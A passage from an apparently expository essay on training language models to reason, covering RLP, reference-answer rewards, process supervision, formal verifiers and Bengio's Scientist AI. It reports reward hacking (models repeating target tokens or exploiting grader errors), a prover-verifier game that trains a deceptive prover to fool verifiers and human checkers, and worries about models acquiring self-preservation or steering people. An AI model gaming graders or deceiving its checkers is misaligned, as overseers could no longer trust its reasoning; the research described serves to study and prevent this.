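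Later work varies the form of the reasoning or the scoring. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the method to models that, without generating any text, refine an internal state several times before predicting. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a judge model to test whether a generated passage matches the real one well enough, for instance in meaning or factual correctness. This rewards a good paraphrase, but the judge still compares the passage with what the author wrote.

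### The gain in log probability

RPT gives the same zero to a near miss and a wild guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead measure how much a rationale c raises the log probability of the token x that actually came next:

r(c) = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far)

Here p is the model's probability after generating the rationale, and p̄ comes from a copy of the model that predicts without one. After each training step, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. It has to move because a frozen copy would soon be too different for a useful comparison, but it moves slowly because always matching the current model would push the rewards towards zero.

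In the main set-up, the model generates 16 rationales for each context. Each rationale's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, multiplied by 16/15 because the average includes the rationale's own reward. The update makes the tokens of rationales with positive advantages more probable and those of rationales with negative advantages less probable. RLP does not train directly on the tokens of the text, but the update also changes the model's predictions because the same network generates the rationales and makes the predictions.

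If all 16 rationales make the prediction worse, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this is sound, because moving probability from worse rationales to less harmful ones raises the expected reward. They also prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in average log loss that the rationale produces. RLP therefore keeps the prediction objective and uses it to score rationales.

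The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, and a billion tokens of text. To save computation, the researchers applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token in each document. They compared RLP with ordinary pre-training on the same text and then gave every model identical post-training. The scores are averages over tests in mathematics and science.

| Training | Before post-training | After post-training |
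|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Continued ordinary pre-training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound with post-training. The table shows that the gains last, but RLP's lead over ordinary pre-training halves after post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

Generating rationales takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also compared RLP with ordinary pre-training on about 35 times as much text. Ordinary pre-training scored 38.0% and RLP scored 43.4%. In a comparison with RPT that used equal computation, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. RLP also reached 42.1% with text from web pages, which suggests that it does not depend on specially prepared problems. But the model needs enough room to reason, and when the researchers capped its output at 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, below the untrained model's 34.0%.

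RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model from 42.8% to 61.3%, although the score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After post-training, the lead was again much smaller, 68.1% against 65.3%. The method's inventors reported all these figures, but the pattern is consistent enough to support the claim that RLP helps models with mathematics and science.

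### Two rationales about the bridge

In the example of the eleventh text about the bridge, the copy of the model that predicts without a rationale might give "yes" a probability of 0.5. With the rationale that most writers copy the notice, the probability rises to 0.7. If the model instead reasons by counting the notice once and weighing it against the three measurements, the probability falls to 1/17. The reward depends on what the eleventh writer writes next, which is "yes" seven times in ten.

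| Rationale | Reward if the text says "yes" | Reward if the text says "no" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most writers copy the notice | +0.34 | −0.51 | +0.08 |
| The measurements outweigh the notice | −2.14 | +0.63 | −1.31 |

Each average is the log loss at even odds minus the log loss at the probability the rationale leads to. If a group contained only these two rationales, the average advantage would be +1.39 for the copying rationale and −1.39 for the measuring rationale, so training would make the first more common and the second rarer.

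RLP penalizes defeaters here too. A rationale that includes the fact that the notice predates the flood, and so lowers the probability of "yes" to 1/65, earns an average reward of −2.23 if people keep copying the notice.

The copying rationale is good reasoning about the next writer. It is an explanatory reason because it explains why the text will say what it does, while the measurements are evidential reasons because they support a claim about the bridge. RPT and RLP reward explanatory reasons for what people wrote, and these are also evidential reasons only when people write things because the evidence supports them.

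A defender of RLP could reply that a model can do both kinds of reasoning. It might weigh the measurements, conclude that the bridge will probably give way, and then add that the next writer is likely to have copied the notice. If it then gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, this rationale also earns +0.08. So the reward penalises the model for letting its conclusion about the bridge decide the prediction, but not for thinking about the bridge. It doesn't reward that thinking either, since the remark about copying would have earned as much by itself.

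The reward does not depend on the quality of the argument. A rationale that only stated "yes" would score the same as one that explained why, if both moved the probability to 0.7. Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of Quiet-STaR, that models tend to exploit its reward by repeating the target token in the rationale. RLP does at least require that generating a rationale make a difference to the prediction, which is part of what the basis test requires. Experiments on finished models are needed to determine whether the considerations stated in the rationale make that difference.

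Hatamizadeh and colleagues also discuss the worry that a model which scores its own rationales might learn to be confident instead of correct. They answer that a rationale is rewarded only if it raises the probability of the correct continuation. This rules out rewarding empty confidence, but the "correct" continuation is whatever the corpus contains. They also point out that RLP improves results on tests with objectively checkable answers. That is better evidence, though it comes from mathematics and science, where published answers are usually right.

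### Scoring a rationale by the reference answer

Many questions have a good answer on record but no program that could check a new one. Native Reasoning Training, the method that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, propose, uses such pairs of questions and reference answers. The model generates a rationale, and the training procedure then computes the probability it would give to each token of the reference answer:

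cᵢ = P(yᵢ | question, rationale, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

R = f(c₁, …, c_T)

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reference answer, and f combines their probabilities into one reward. Wang and colleagues treat three earlier methods as choices of f. JLB adds the log probabilities, Verifree multiplies the probabilities, and RLPR averages them.

Rewarding the ordinary average of token probabilities can discourage useful reasoning. Suppose a ten-token answer contains nine easy words, each with a probability of 0.99, and one difficult number with a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.90. A rationale that works out the number raises the number's probability to 0.9 but lowers each easy word's to 0.89. The average falls to 0.89, so the model scores higher without the rationale.

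Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that the model finds hard. In their most successful version on the two Llama models they tested,

R = −Σ cᵢ log bᵢ

where bᵢ is the probability of the token without a rationale. In the ten-token example, this reward rises from 0.32 to 2.15, because nearly all the weight falls on the number. They also tested the geometric mean, which one very improbable token can drag down. It rises from 0.79 to 0.89 in the example.

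The researchers update the model in two ways. First, they score each rationale by subtracting the reward that an empty rationale would earn from its reward and setting negative results to zero. Rationales that score better than the rest of their group of eight become more probable. Second, they train the model on the reference answer itself, with extra weight on the hard tokens, whereas RLP updates only the rationale.

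Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-answer pairs and compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs and with their own versions of JLB, Verifree and RLPR. On Llama-3.1-8B, they report average scores across nine tests of 46.0% for supervised fine-tuning, 50.8% for RLPR and 56.2% for the version of their method with logarithmic weights. The individual scores they report average about two points lower, but the order is the same. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where their method scored 76.0% and supervised fine-tuning scored 29.0%. RLPR reached 65.0%, although its rationales became short and repetitive during training, as we would expect from the ten-token example.

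Results were much less striking on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Native Reasoning Training, logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5% | 46.1% |

The experiment was not designed to explain these differences, and the training pairs may have contained little about misconceptions. Still, the method more than doubled one model's score on school mathematics while barely changing how often that model avoided common misconceptions.

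In the bridge example, the reward depends heavily on the reference answer. In the simplest case, the answer is a single token and the reward is its probability with the rationale minus its probability without one, or zero if the difference is negative. If the reference answer is "no", the measuring rationale receives 16/17 − 0.5, or 0.44, and the copying rationale receives nothing. If the person who wrote the reference answer had copied the notice instead, the copying rationale would receive 0.20 and the measuring rationale nothing.

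### Choosing better text

Developers can choose texts and answers in which the two kinds of reason coincide more often. With RLP, the measuring rationale gets a positive average reward when fewer than about 23% of the writers say "yes". If developers kept only texts by people who had measured carefully, and one in ten of those people still said "yes", its average reward would be +0.36. If they used only a verified answer, and it was "no", the reward would be +0.63.

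This is a good reply for subjects such as mathematics. OmniMATH consists of competition problems with published solutions, so the next token is usually part of a correct argument, and working out the mathematics is often the best way to predict it. This also helps explain the strong results on mathematical tests. For these subjects, rewarding rationales that improve prediction probably trains models to follow evidential reasons to a large extent.

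But the reply gives up some of what makes these objectives attractive. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say an advantage of RLP is that it works on any text, without a checker or a curated set of problems. If developers have to select text for reliability, they need a way to tell which writers are reliable, and the reward cannot provide one. They can often check the answers in mathematics, but on a disputed question in history, a reference answer may record only one expert's view, and a model that predicts it well may have learned the expert's opinions.

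Training on perfectly reliable text would still reward explanatory reasons. Even if every formula in the lesson on vectors were correct, the model could improve its prediction by noticing how textbook authors arrange their headings. A verified answer doesn't guarantee a good rationale either, as the yes-or-no questions in STaR showed. If the reference answer about the bridge is "no", a rationale that appeals to an unlucky date on the notice receives as much reward as one that weighs the measurements, provided that both raise the probability of "no" by the same amount. Preventing this requires rewarding the steps themselves.

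## Rewarding steps that can be checked

Developers can reward each step of a rationale to keep it from earning the full reward by luck. This is called process supervision, while training with feedback on only the final answer is called outcome supervision. In process supervision, a person or program must judge whether each step is sound, so the objective can track reasons no better than that judge does.

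### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained some versions with STaR, which keeps a model's own solutions if they reach the right answer. Other versions learned from solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision because the model has to reproduce every step.

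Each model generated 96 solutions to a problem, and a selection rule picked one. The simplest rule took the most common answer. Another used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether solutions reached the right answer, and a process reward model learns from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each solution. For each version they assessed, the researchers had people check the reasoning in 200 solutions with right answers.

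| Training | Selection rule | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

When an outcome reward model chose the solution, the two kinds of training differed by less than two percentage points in their rate of wrong answers, but wrong reasoning was nearly three times as common after training on answers alone. Counting only right answers would have missed most of this difference. Its size is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% rate of wrong reasoning falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

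Uesato and colleagues also found that outcome reward models agreed more closely with the annotators' judgments of steps than with the outcomes they were trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Its answers are whole numbers, so a solution with a wrong step rarely reaches the right answer, and the outcome is good evidence of whether the steps are correct. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck, so a reward model trained on outcomes would probably learn much less about reasoning.

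In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved to the harder problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. The 78% is the share of problems answered correctly, so it does not show how many of those answers followed from sound reasoning.

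A step grader's marks also have to become a single score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is free of error:

score = P(step 1 is correct) × … × P(step K is correct)

When step scores are multiplied together, a solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.17, although the average is still 0.90. Multiplying suits a calculation, in which one mistake ruins everything after it. It suits the bridge less well, because if one of three independent measurements is faulty, the other two still count.

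### How rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

Rewarding answers alone might still improve reasoning, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends this view. Its set-up marks the rationale and the answer separately but bases the reward on the answer alone. Suppose that a share s of the model's rationales are sound, that sound ones reach the right answer with probability a, and that unsound ones do so with probability b. The average reward is sa + (1 − s)b, so on average the two kinds of rationale differ from it by

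sound: (1 − s)(a − b)

unsound: −s(a − b)

Training makes rationales with above-average rewards more common, so it favours sound reasoning whenever a is larger than b. If half the rationales are sound, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, sound rationales earn on average 0.4 more than the overall average reward and unsound ones 0.4 less. On yes-or-no questions b may be about 0.5, which halves both differences. If the reference answers are copied mistakes, a can be smaller than b, and training then discourages sound reasoning.

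The argument concerns averages, so rationales that reach the right answer by luck still earn rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the opposing case. One of its checks tests whether a separate model can predict the answer from the question and the rationale, as it should be able to if the rationale supports the answer. The two positions are compatible, because outcome rewards can favor valid reasoning on average without guaranteeing it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a score for measuring this tendency, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and valid reasoning.

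### What a checker guarantees

A process reward model is itself a trained network, and another model trained to score well on it tends to find its mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic errors in a step grader without reasoning any better. Existing graders also typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

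One remedy is to replace the trained grader with a fixed program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against its declared input and output types. A step that should return a length but returns a date fails. This check needs no human labels, and a model can't trick it into accepting the wrong type, but a step that returns the wrong length still passes.

Proof assistants such as Lean go much further. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can confirm that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. *Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a short proof that A implies (B implies A). The proof assumes A, and then assumes B. A still holds, so B implies A. Since this followed from assuming A, A implies (B implies A). In Lean, the proof is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and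 returns the proof of A. If a model wrote a function that returned the proof of B instead, the kernel would reject it. A developer can give a reward of 1 for a proof the kernel accepts and 0 for anything else.

If Lean's kernel has no bugs, a proof it accepts shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant, or whether premises about the world are true. For example, Lean can confirm that a beam able to carry 40 tonnes can carry a 30-tonne lorry, but the 40-tonne figure comes from a measurement that Lean cannot check.

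It also leaves open whether the model's ordinary prose matches its proof. *VeriLogic* (2026) tries to connect the two by giving separate rewards for a verdict, for the proof offered for it, and for agreement between them. If the model correctly judges a statement true but its proof fails, it earns only the reward for the verdict. *VeriLogic* acknowledges that these checks do not verify every step written in natural language.

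Some checkers use an interactive proof, in which a prover makes a claim and a verifier with much less computing power asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) sets out the two standard requirements. Completeness means that the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

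The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how little work a verifier may need. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6, and offers as proof that

3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6

The verifier checks that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 and that 6 divides both 30 and 84. These checks prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 30 and 84 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so it cannot be larger than 6. However it was trained, a model that answered 3 would fail, because it would have to write 3 as a whole multiple of 30 plus a whole multiple of 84, and every such sum is a multiple of 6.

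Amit and colleagues use this idea in self-proving models, which generate an answer and then have to prove it correct. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, a fixed verifier, specified by hand, questions the model about each answer. Soundness depends on the verifier and holds for every possible model, so it protects the user on the particular question she asked, whereas high accuracy on a test would show only that the model is usually right. The model may still fail to prove some true answers, and the method requires a subject for which somebody can write a sound verifier.

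Prover-verifier games replace the fixed verifier with a trained one. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a larger model in an honest role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a deceptive role for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The deceptive solutions expose weaknesses that the verifier can then be trained to avoid. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the honest ones more accurately but the deceptive ones less accurately.

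Theorists have studied when the stable outcomes of prover-verifier games amount to valid proof systems. A verifier at a given stage of training has no such guarantee, because a new prover may use a trick that did not appear in the verifier's training. *Human-LLM Deliberation* distinguishes limiting false acceptances for every possible prover from limiting the average error over some range of tasks. It is about a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes, which is the usual situation outside mathematics.

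### How many examples a learner needs

Checked steps take a lot of work to produce, so it matters how much a learner gains from them. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a simple model. An unknown rule produces one token at a time, and the token after T steps is the answer. The learner sees problems with either just their answers or all T tokens, and in both cases it is tested only on answers.

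The number of examples the learner needs depends on T and on how varied the candidate rules are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, d. For yes-or-no outputs, d is the largest number of inputs on which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples grows at most in proportion to d log T when the learner sees the steps, but can grow in proportion to d × T when it sees only answers.

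Suppose that d is 10 and solutions have T = 1,000 steps. For some families of rules, any learner trained on fewer than 5,000 answers will probably get at least a quarter of new problems wrong for some rule in the family. If the learner sees the steps, roughly d log T worked solutions are enough, which is about 70, ignoring constant factors and the accuracy required. The same rule applies at every step, so one worked solution gives 1,000 examples of it, while an answer alone shows only the result of applying it 1,000 times.

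Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that if d is finite, the number of worked solutions a learner needs does not grow with T at all. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between none and proportional to T, so for some families of rules, hiding the steps barely increases it. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then gave a practical method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the worked solutions and chooses each token by majority vote. With two possible tokens, this method needs as few examples as any method could, up to a constant factor.

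The value of a worked solution also depends on what its steps reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a quantity I that measures how well the steps and answers together expose rules that give wrong answers. For each rule whose answers are wrong more than a chosen share of the time, they take the probability that it matches the true rule on both the steps and the answer of a random problem. I is minus the logarithm of the largest such probability. With N candidate rules and an acceptable chance δ of failure, the learner needs at most

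(log N + log 1/δ) / I

examples. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and δ is 0.05, which makes the top line 9.9. The most elusive bad rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of problems but shows different steps on half of them. From answers alone, I is −log 0.99, or 0.01, and the formula gives 986 examples. When the learner sees the steps, I is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and 15 examples are enough.

In simulations with small abstract machines that read strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that showing a machine's internal states would make each example about 600 times as valuable, and the observed gain was between 100 and 1,000 times. For a simpler rule that computes each symbol from the previous eight, the predicted gain was sixfold and the observed gain was about fivefold. Showing steps that are unrelated to the answer brings no gain.

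Training on steps can also do harm. All the results so far assume that some candidate rule produces both the steps and the answers. If a candidate fits the answers perfectly but none fits the steps, a learner that tries to match both has no guarantee of learning anything, while one that ignores the steps can still succeed. A mechanic's records could have this defect if he always writes down the gauge reading but recommends new brake pads whenever he is short of his sales target. The recorded steps would not be the ones that led to his recommendation. The theory therefore shows the value of the reasons that actually produced an answer, and people's stated reasons have that value only when they are the ones that produced it.

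*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) presents an apparently contrary theorem. Under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The number of steps is itself such a factor, so the theorem is consistent with a thousandfold difference in examples, which would matter to a developer who had to pay for them. The paper suggests that any gap seen in practice comes mainly from imperfect algorithms. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the theorem does not establish it for language models.

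Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, add an analysis of what happens when a model reasons for longer than its training examples did. Their model learns to fit a straight-line relationship with D unknown weights to L data points by making repeated small corrections. It trains on M problems, each with K corrections worked out. The first correction starts from zero and so contains no information about how to use a current estimate, which leaves M(K − 1) useful steps. When the problems are large, the model learns the correct procedure if

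M(K − 1)/D > 1 and M(K − 1)/D > D/L

With 100 weights and 200 data points per problem, the model needs more than 100 useful steps, and with only 50 data points it needs more than 200 steps. Above the threshold, its corrections stay right even when K exceeds the value used in training, so a finite set of worked examples can teach a rule that extends beyond them.

Below the threshold, more supervision can increase a model's error. If each problem has fewer data points than weights, a model with few training steps makes errors that accumulate slowly. With more training steps, it learns to build on its current estimate but uses it wrongly, so each correction magnifies the previous error. The error stops growing and then disappears only with further examples. Takanami and Pehlevan compare the problem to learning to sort from lists without repeated items, which fit both "sort" and "remove duplicates,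 then sort". This is a version of Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus that one more example would solve. They observed the same rise and fall in error in small attention networks with fewer simplifying restrictions. Whether it occurs in large language models is unknown, but a developer who rewards checked steps would be wise to test solutions longer than those in training.

### Graders and rubrics

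Many subjects between mathematics and ethics have some steps that can be checked. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a grader to judge each step of biological laboratory protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with systems that look up documents to answer questions, and notes that most research on step grading concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. For systems that look up documents, a step must also be supported by the retrieved passage. If a rationale says that an inspection report gives a sag of three centimetres, a grader can check the figure against the report, although the report may be wrong.

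In ethics, developers have to rely mainly on people's judgment or on a language model with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the marks:

R = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the grader's mark for criterion i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight the rubric's author gave it. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses similar criteria for steps in many subjects. A good step must be correct, consistent with known principles, easy to verify, appropriate to the steps before it and a sensible direction to take. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. This rule may keep the marks reliable, but it penalises true and important considerations that are hard to confirm.

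The marks measure what the grader accepts. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a verifier as something that should output "yes" when a step is a valid inference from what came before, as judged by a source such as a human expert. A perfect verifier would always agree with the expert. In mathematics, a proof usually supports the expert's opinion. But in a slave-owning society, a panel of respected citizens might have given full marks to a defence of slavery that cited scripture, law and custom, since all of these were "known principles". Rewarding what graders judge to be good reasons is better than rewarding whatever people write, because developers can choose careful graders and ask them to explain their marks, but as with the prediction objective, the rewarded reasons may not be good ones.

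Defenders of rubrics can reply that reasons are easier to judge than verdicts, and that judgments of reasons are more stable. Two doctors may disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient that her illness is probably fatal. They can still agree that she asked to know, that an argument for silence took its survival figures from the wrong table, and that "patients are often anxious" does not show that this patient would rather not know. A grader can mark these points without deciding what the doctor should do. If opinion later shifts towards greater frankness, the marks will not have to change.

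The evidence for this reply is mixed, and none of it comes from ethics. In the common divisor example, checking a reason can take far less work than finding the answer, but there a proof can establish that the answer is correct. The reward models trained on outcomes came to agree with judgments of steps, which suggests that soundness may sometimes be the easier thing for a network to learn. Kirchner's game shows that training can make reasons easier for people to judge when the solutions are honest, but can make people worse judges when the solutions are deceptive.

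In school mathematics, the best figures indicate that final answers are easier to judge consistently than reasoning. Uesato and colleagues could mark final answers by matching numbers exactly, but their annotators disagreed about steps even when they had a correct solution to consult. The researchers discarded about 20% of the step data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. Ethics has no answer key, so judgments of reasons there only have to be more stable than judgments of contested conclusions. They plausibly are, but showing this would take a study in which the same people mark both the arguments and the conclusions, then mark them again some months later.

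Even if the reply is right, it covers only part of a moral argument. The case for telling the patient and the case against it may both be free of factual errors and bad inferences. They differ on a step such as "honesty matters more here than sparing her distress", and graders who disagree about the verdict will usually disagree about that step too. A rubric could leave that step unscored and reward only the steps on which graders with different moral views agree. A model trained this way would learn to drop the wrong survival figures, but it would not learn from the reward whether to tell her.

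## Estimating whether a claim is true instead of whether it is said

Rubrics reward a model for giving answers that graders accept, and log loss rewards it for predicting what people write. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors want to train a model to estimate how probable a claim is, given everything in its training data, in a design they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains its observations instead of imitating the people who produced them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into definitions, requirements and theorems.

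Their main motive is safety. They worry that a model trained to imitate people will pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that a model rewarded for pleasing people will learn to steer them. But the design is also the most direct attempt to replace the prediction objective, because it trains a model to estimate the probability that X is true, while log loss trains it to estimate the probability that the next text states X.

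The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, gives an example in which the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

### Separating assertions from facts

Before training, a program rewrites each source as a record that is true even if the source is wrong. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but the record states only that the society made it, which is true. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. It includes who made the statement, where and when, so the model can learn how reliable different sources are. This also works for text that is neither true nor false, such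 as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

The program uses factual wording only for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proved statements. By default, it records everything else as a communication act. The ten texts about the bridge would become seven records of people asserting that it can bear a loaded lorry and three of people asserting that it cannot, with no factual record of whether it can.

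This rewriting would not be enough by itself, because training a model on such records with log loss would teach it to predict who asserts what, but not to estimate whether the assertions are true.

### Putting the truth of a claim into its explanation

The next step uses latent variables, which are features of the world that the data do not record and the model has to infer. Whenever the model explains a record of the form "S asserted X", the design requires the explanation to include "X is true" as a latent variable. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that on most subjects, including history, psychology and what people want, the model can learn only from what people communicate. The requirement makes it assign a probability to the claim itself on those subjects too.

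Such a variable can also improve predictions. If each of the three people who measured the bridge is right four times in five, then

P(the next measurer writes "no") = 0.2 × P(the bridge will hold) + 0.8 × P(it will not)

At even odds, the formula gives 0.5 for the first measurer. After one "no", the probability that the bridge will hold falls to 0.2, and the formula gives 0.68 for the second measurer. After two, it gives 0.76 for the third. The log loss on the three answers is 0.69, 0.39 and 0.27 nats, so a model that tracks the bridge's condition predicts each measurer better than the last. Tracking the condition doesn't help it predict the copiers, who write "yes" regardless of it.

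Another component, the Explainer, proposes other latent variables, such as "this writer copied the notice", and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. The Predictor can answer directly, or the system can sample several sets of statements, work out a prediction from each and average the results. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to quick intuition and the longer route to deliberate reasoning. In their example, a proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess could.

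The Explainer's output resembles a chain of thought, except that each statement has its own probability. An explanation can therefore give high probabilities to both "the bridge will give way" and "this writer copied the notice", and the second statement explains the text. Under RLP, by contrast, a rationale lost reward if the prediction was based on its conclusion about the bridge.

### The odds on the bridge

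The posterior is the probability of a claim given the evidence. For the bridge, we again assume even odds at the start and four independent sources (the notice and the three measurements), each right 80% of the time.

The notice is four times as likely to say that the bridge will hold if it will (0.8) as if it won't (0.2), so it favours safety by 4 to 1. Each measurement favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1. Once the model has taken the notice into account, a copy of it is equally likely either way, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Therefore

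odds against safety = (4 × 4 × 4) / 4 × 1⁷ = 16

The odds against safety are 16 to 1, so "yes" gets a probability of 1/17. The probability would be the same with seventy copies. If the model treated the seven copies as independent checks, the odds would be 4⁷/4³, or 256 to 1 in favour of safety, and "yes" would get 0.996.

So the result depends almost entirely on recognising the copies, but the model does not need to be certain about them. Suppose it starts with even odds on two explanations of the seven texts, that they all repeat one notice or that their writers all checked the bridge separately. If the texts are copies, they are bound to agree once the notice says "yes". If the writers checked separately, all seven checks have to give the same answer while three others give the opposite one. The copying explanation ends up about 65 times as probable as the other, and averaging over both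 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.07, close to 1/17.

The same model can give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an eleventh writer will say "yes". Answering that question with 1/17 would give a high log loss, but here the two questions are worded differently, so they can have different answers.

The design does not guarantee that the model will account for copying, though. The explanation has to include only whether the claim is true, and the Explainer has to propose the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth", because the ideal posterior already averages over every possible explanation. That is correct for the ideal posterior, but a real system can sample only a few explanations. If none of them includes copying, and the Predictor has not learned to allow for it in its direct answers, the system may assign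 a very high probability to the bridge being safe.

### Training towards the posterior

In the formal version, the target for a statement y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is the fixed set of n rewritten records. P₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities before any records come in and favours causal models of the world that have short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to be zero if the Predictor matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula for it. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for a realistic set of statements, so the training procedure cannot compare the Predictor's answers with the right ones.

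The posterior obeys the laws of probability, so an objective that only the posterior minimises must penalise incoherent answers. Log loss favours such answers when the training text is incoherent.

Training must also not reward an answer for its effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback breaks this rule, since a reviewer's approval is an effect of the answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. He could make sure he was right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

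This is roughly what the 2026 paper means by honesty. An honest Predictor's answer depends on the prior, the model class and the data, not on the effects the answer might have. The answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

The paper also argues that overconfident answers become rare as training continues. An answer counts as overconfident if, for example, the Predictor assigns a claim a probability above 0.95 when its posterior probability is below 0.9. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask. It doesn't establish whether training a real network would achieve this convergence, which is the main practical question.

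### Whether facts will dominate the explanations

Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will give a central role to facts about the world. They argue that people's beliefs usually depend on the facts, so a model that includes those facts should predict assertions better. They also argue that a single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain assertions in many different places, while a model limited to communication acts would need a separate account of each.

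Both arguments are reasonable, but they support less than the design needs. In this assumption, a "factual" variable is any property of the world other than a communication act, including a fact about psychology or culture. The best explanation of thousands of sentences about broken mirrors and bad luck is that people repeat a saying. Bengio likewise told 80,000 Hours that a group's false beliefs explain flat-Earth claims. In such cases, facts dominate the explanation, but the truth of the claim is not one of them.

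If people would make a claim whether or not it were true, their making it is no evidence, and the posterior should depend on other sources. Medical records and physics provide plenty of evidence about mirrors. But for a disputed historical event, the only sources may be accounts by partisans who would have written the same thing whether or not it happened. The correct answer is then a probability close to the prior, which is honest but not very useful.

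### Whether factual wording keeps its meaning

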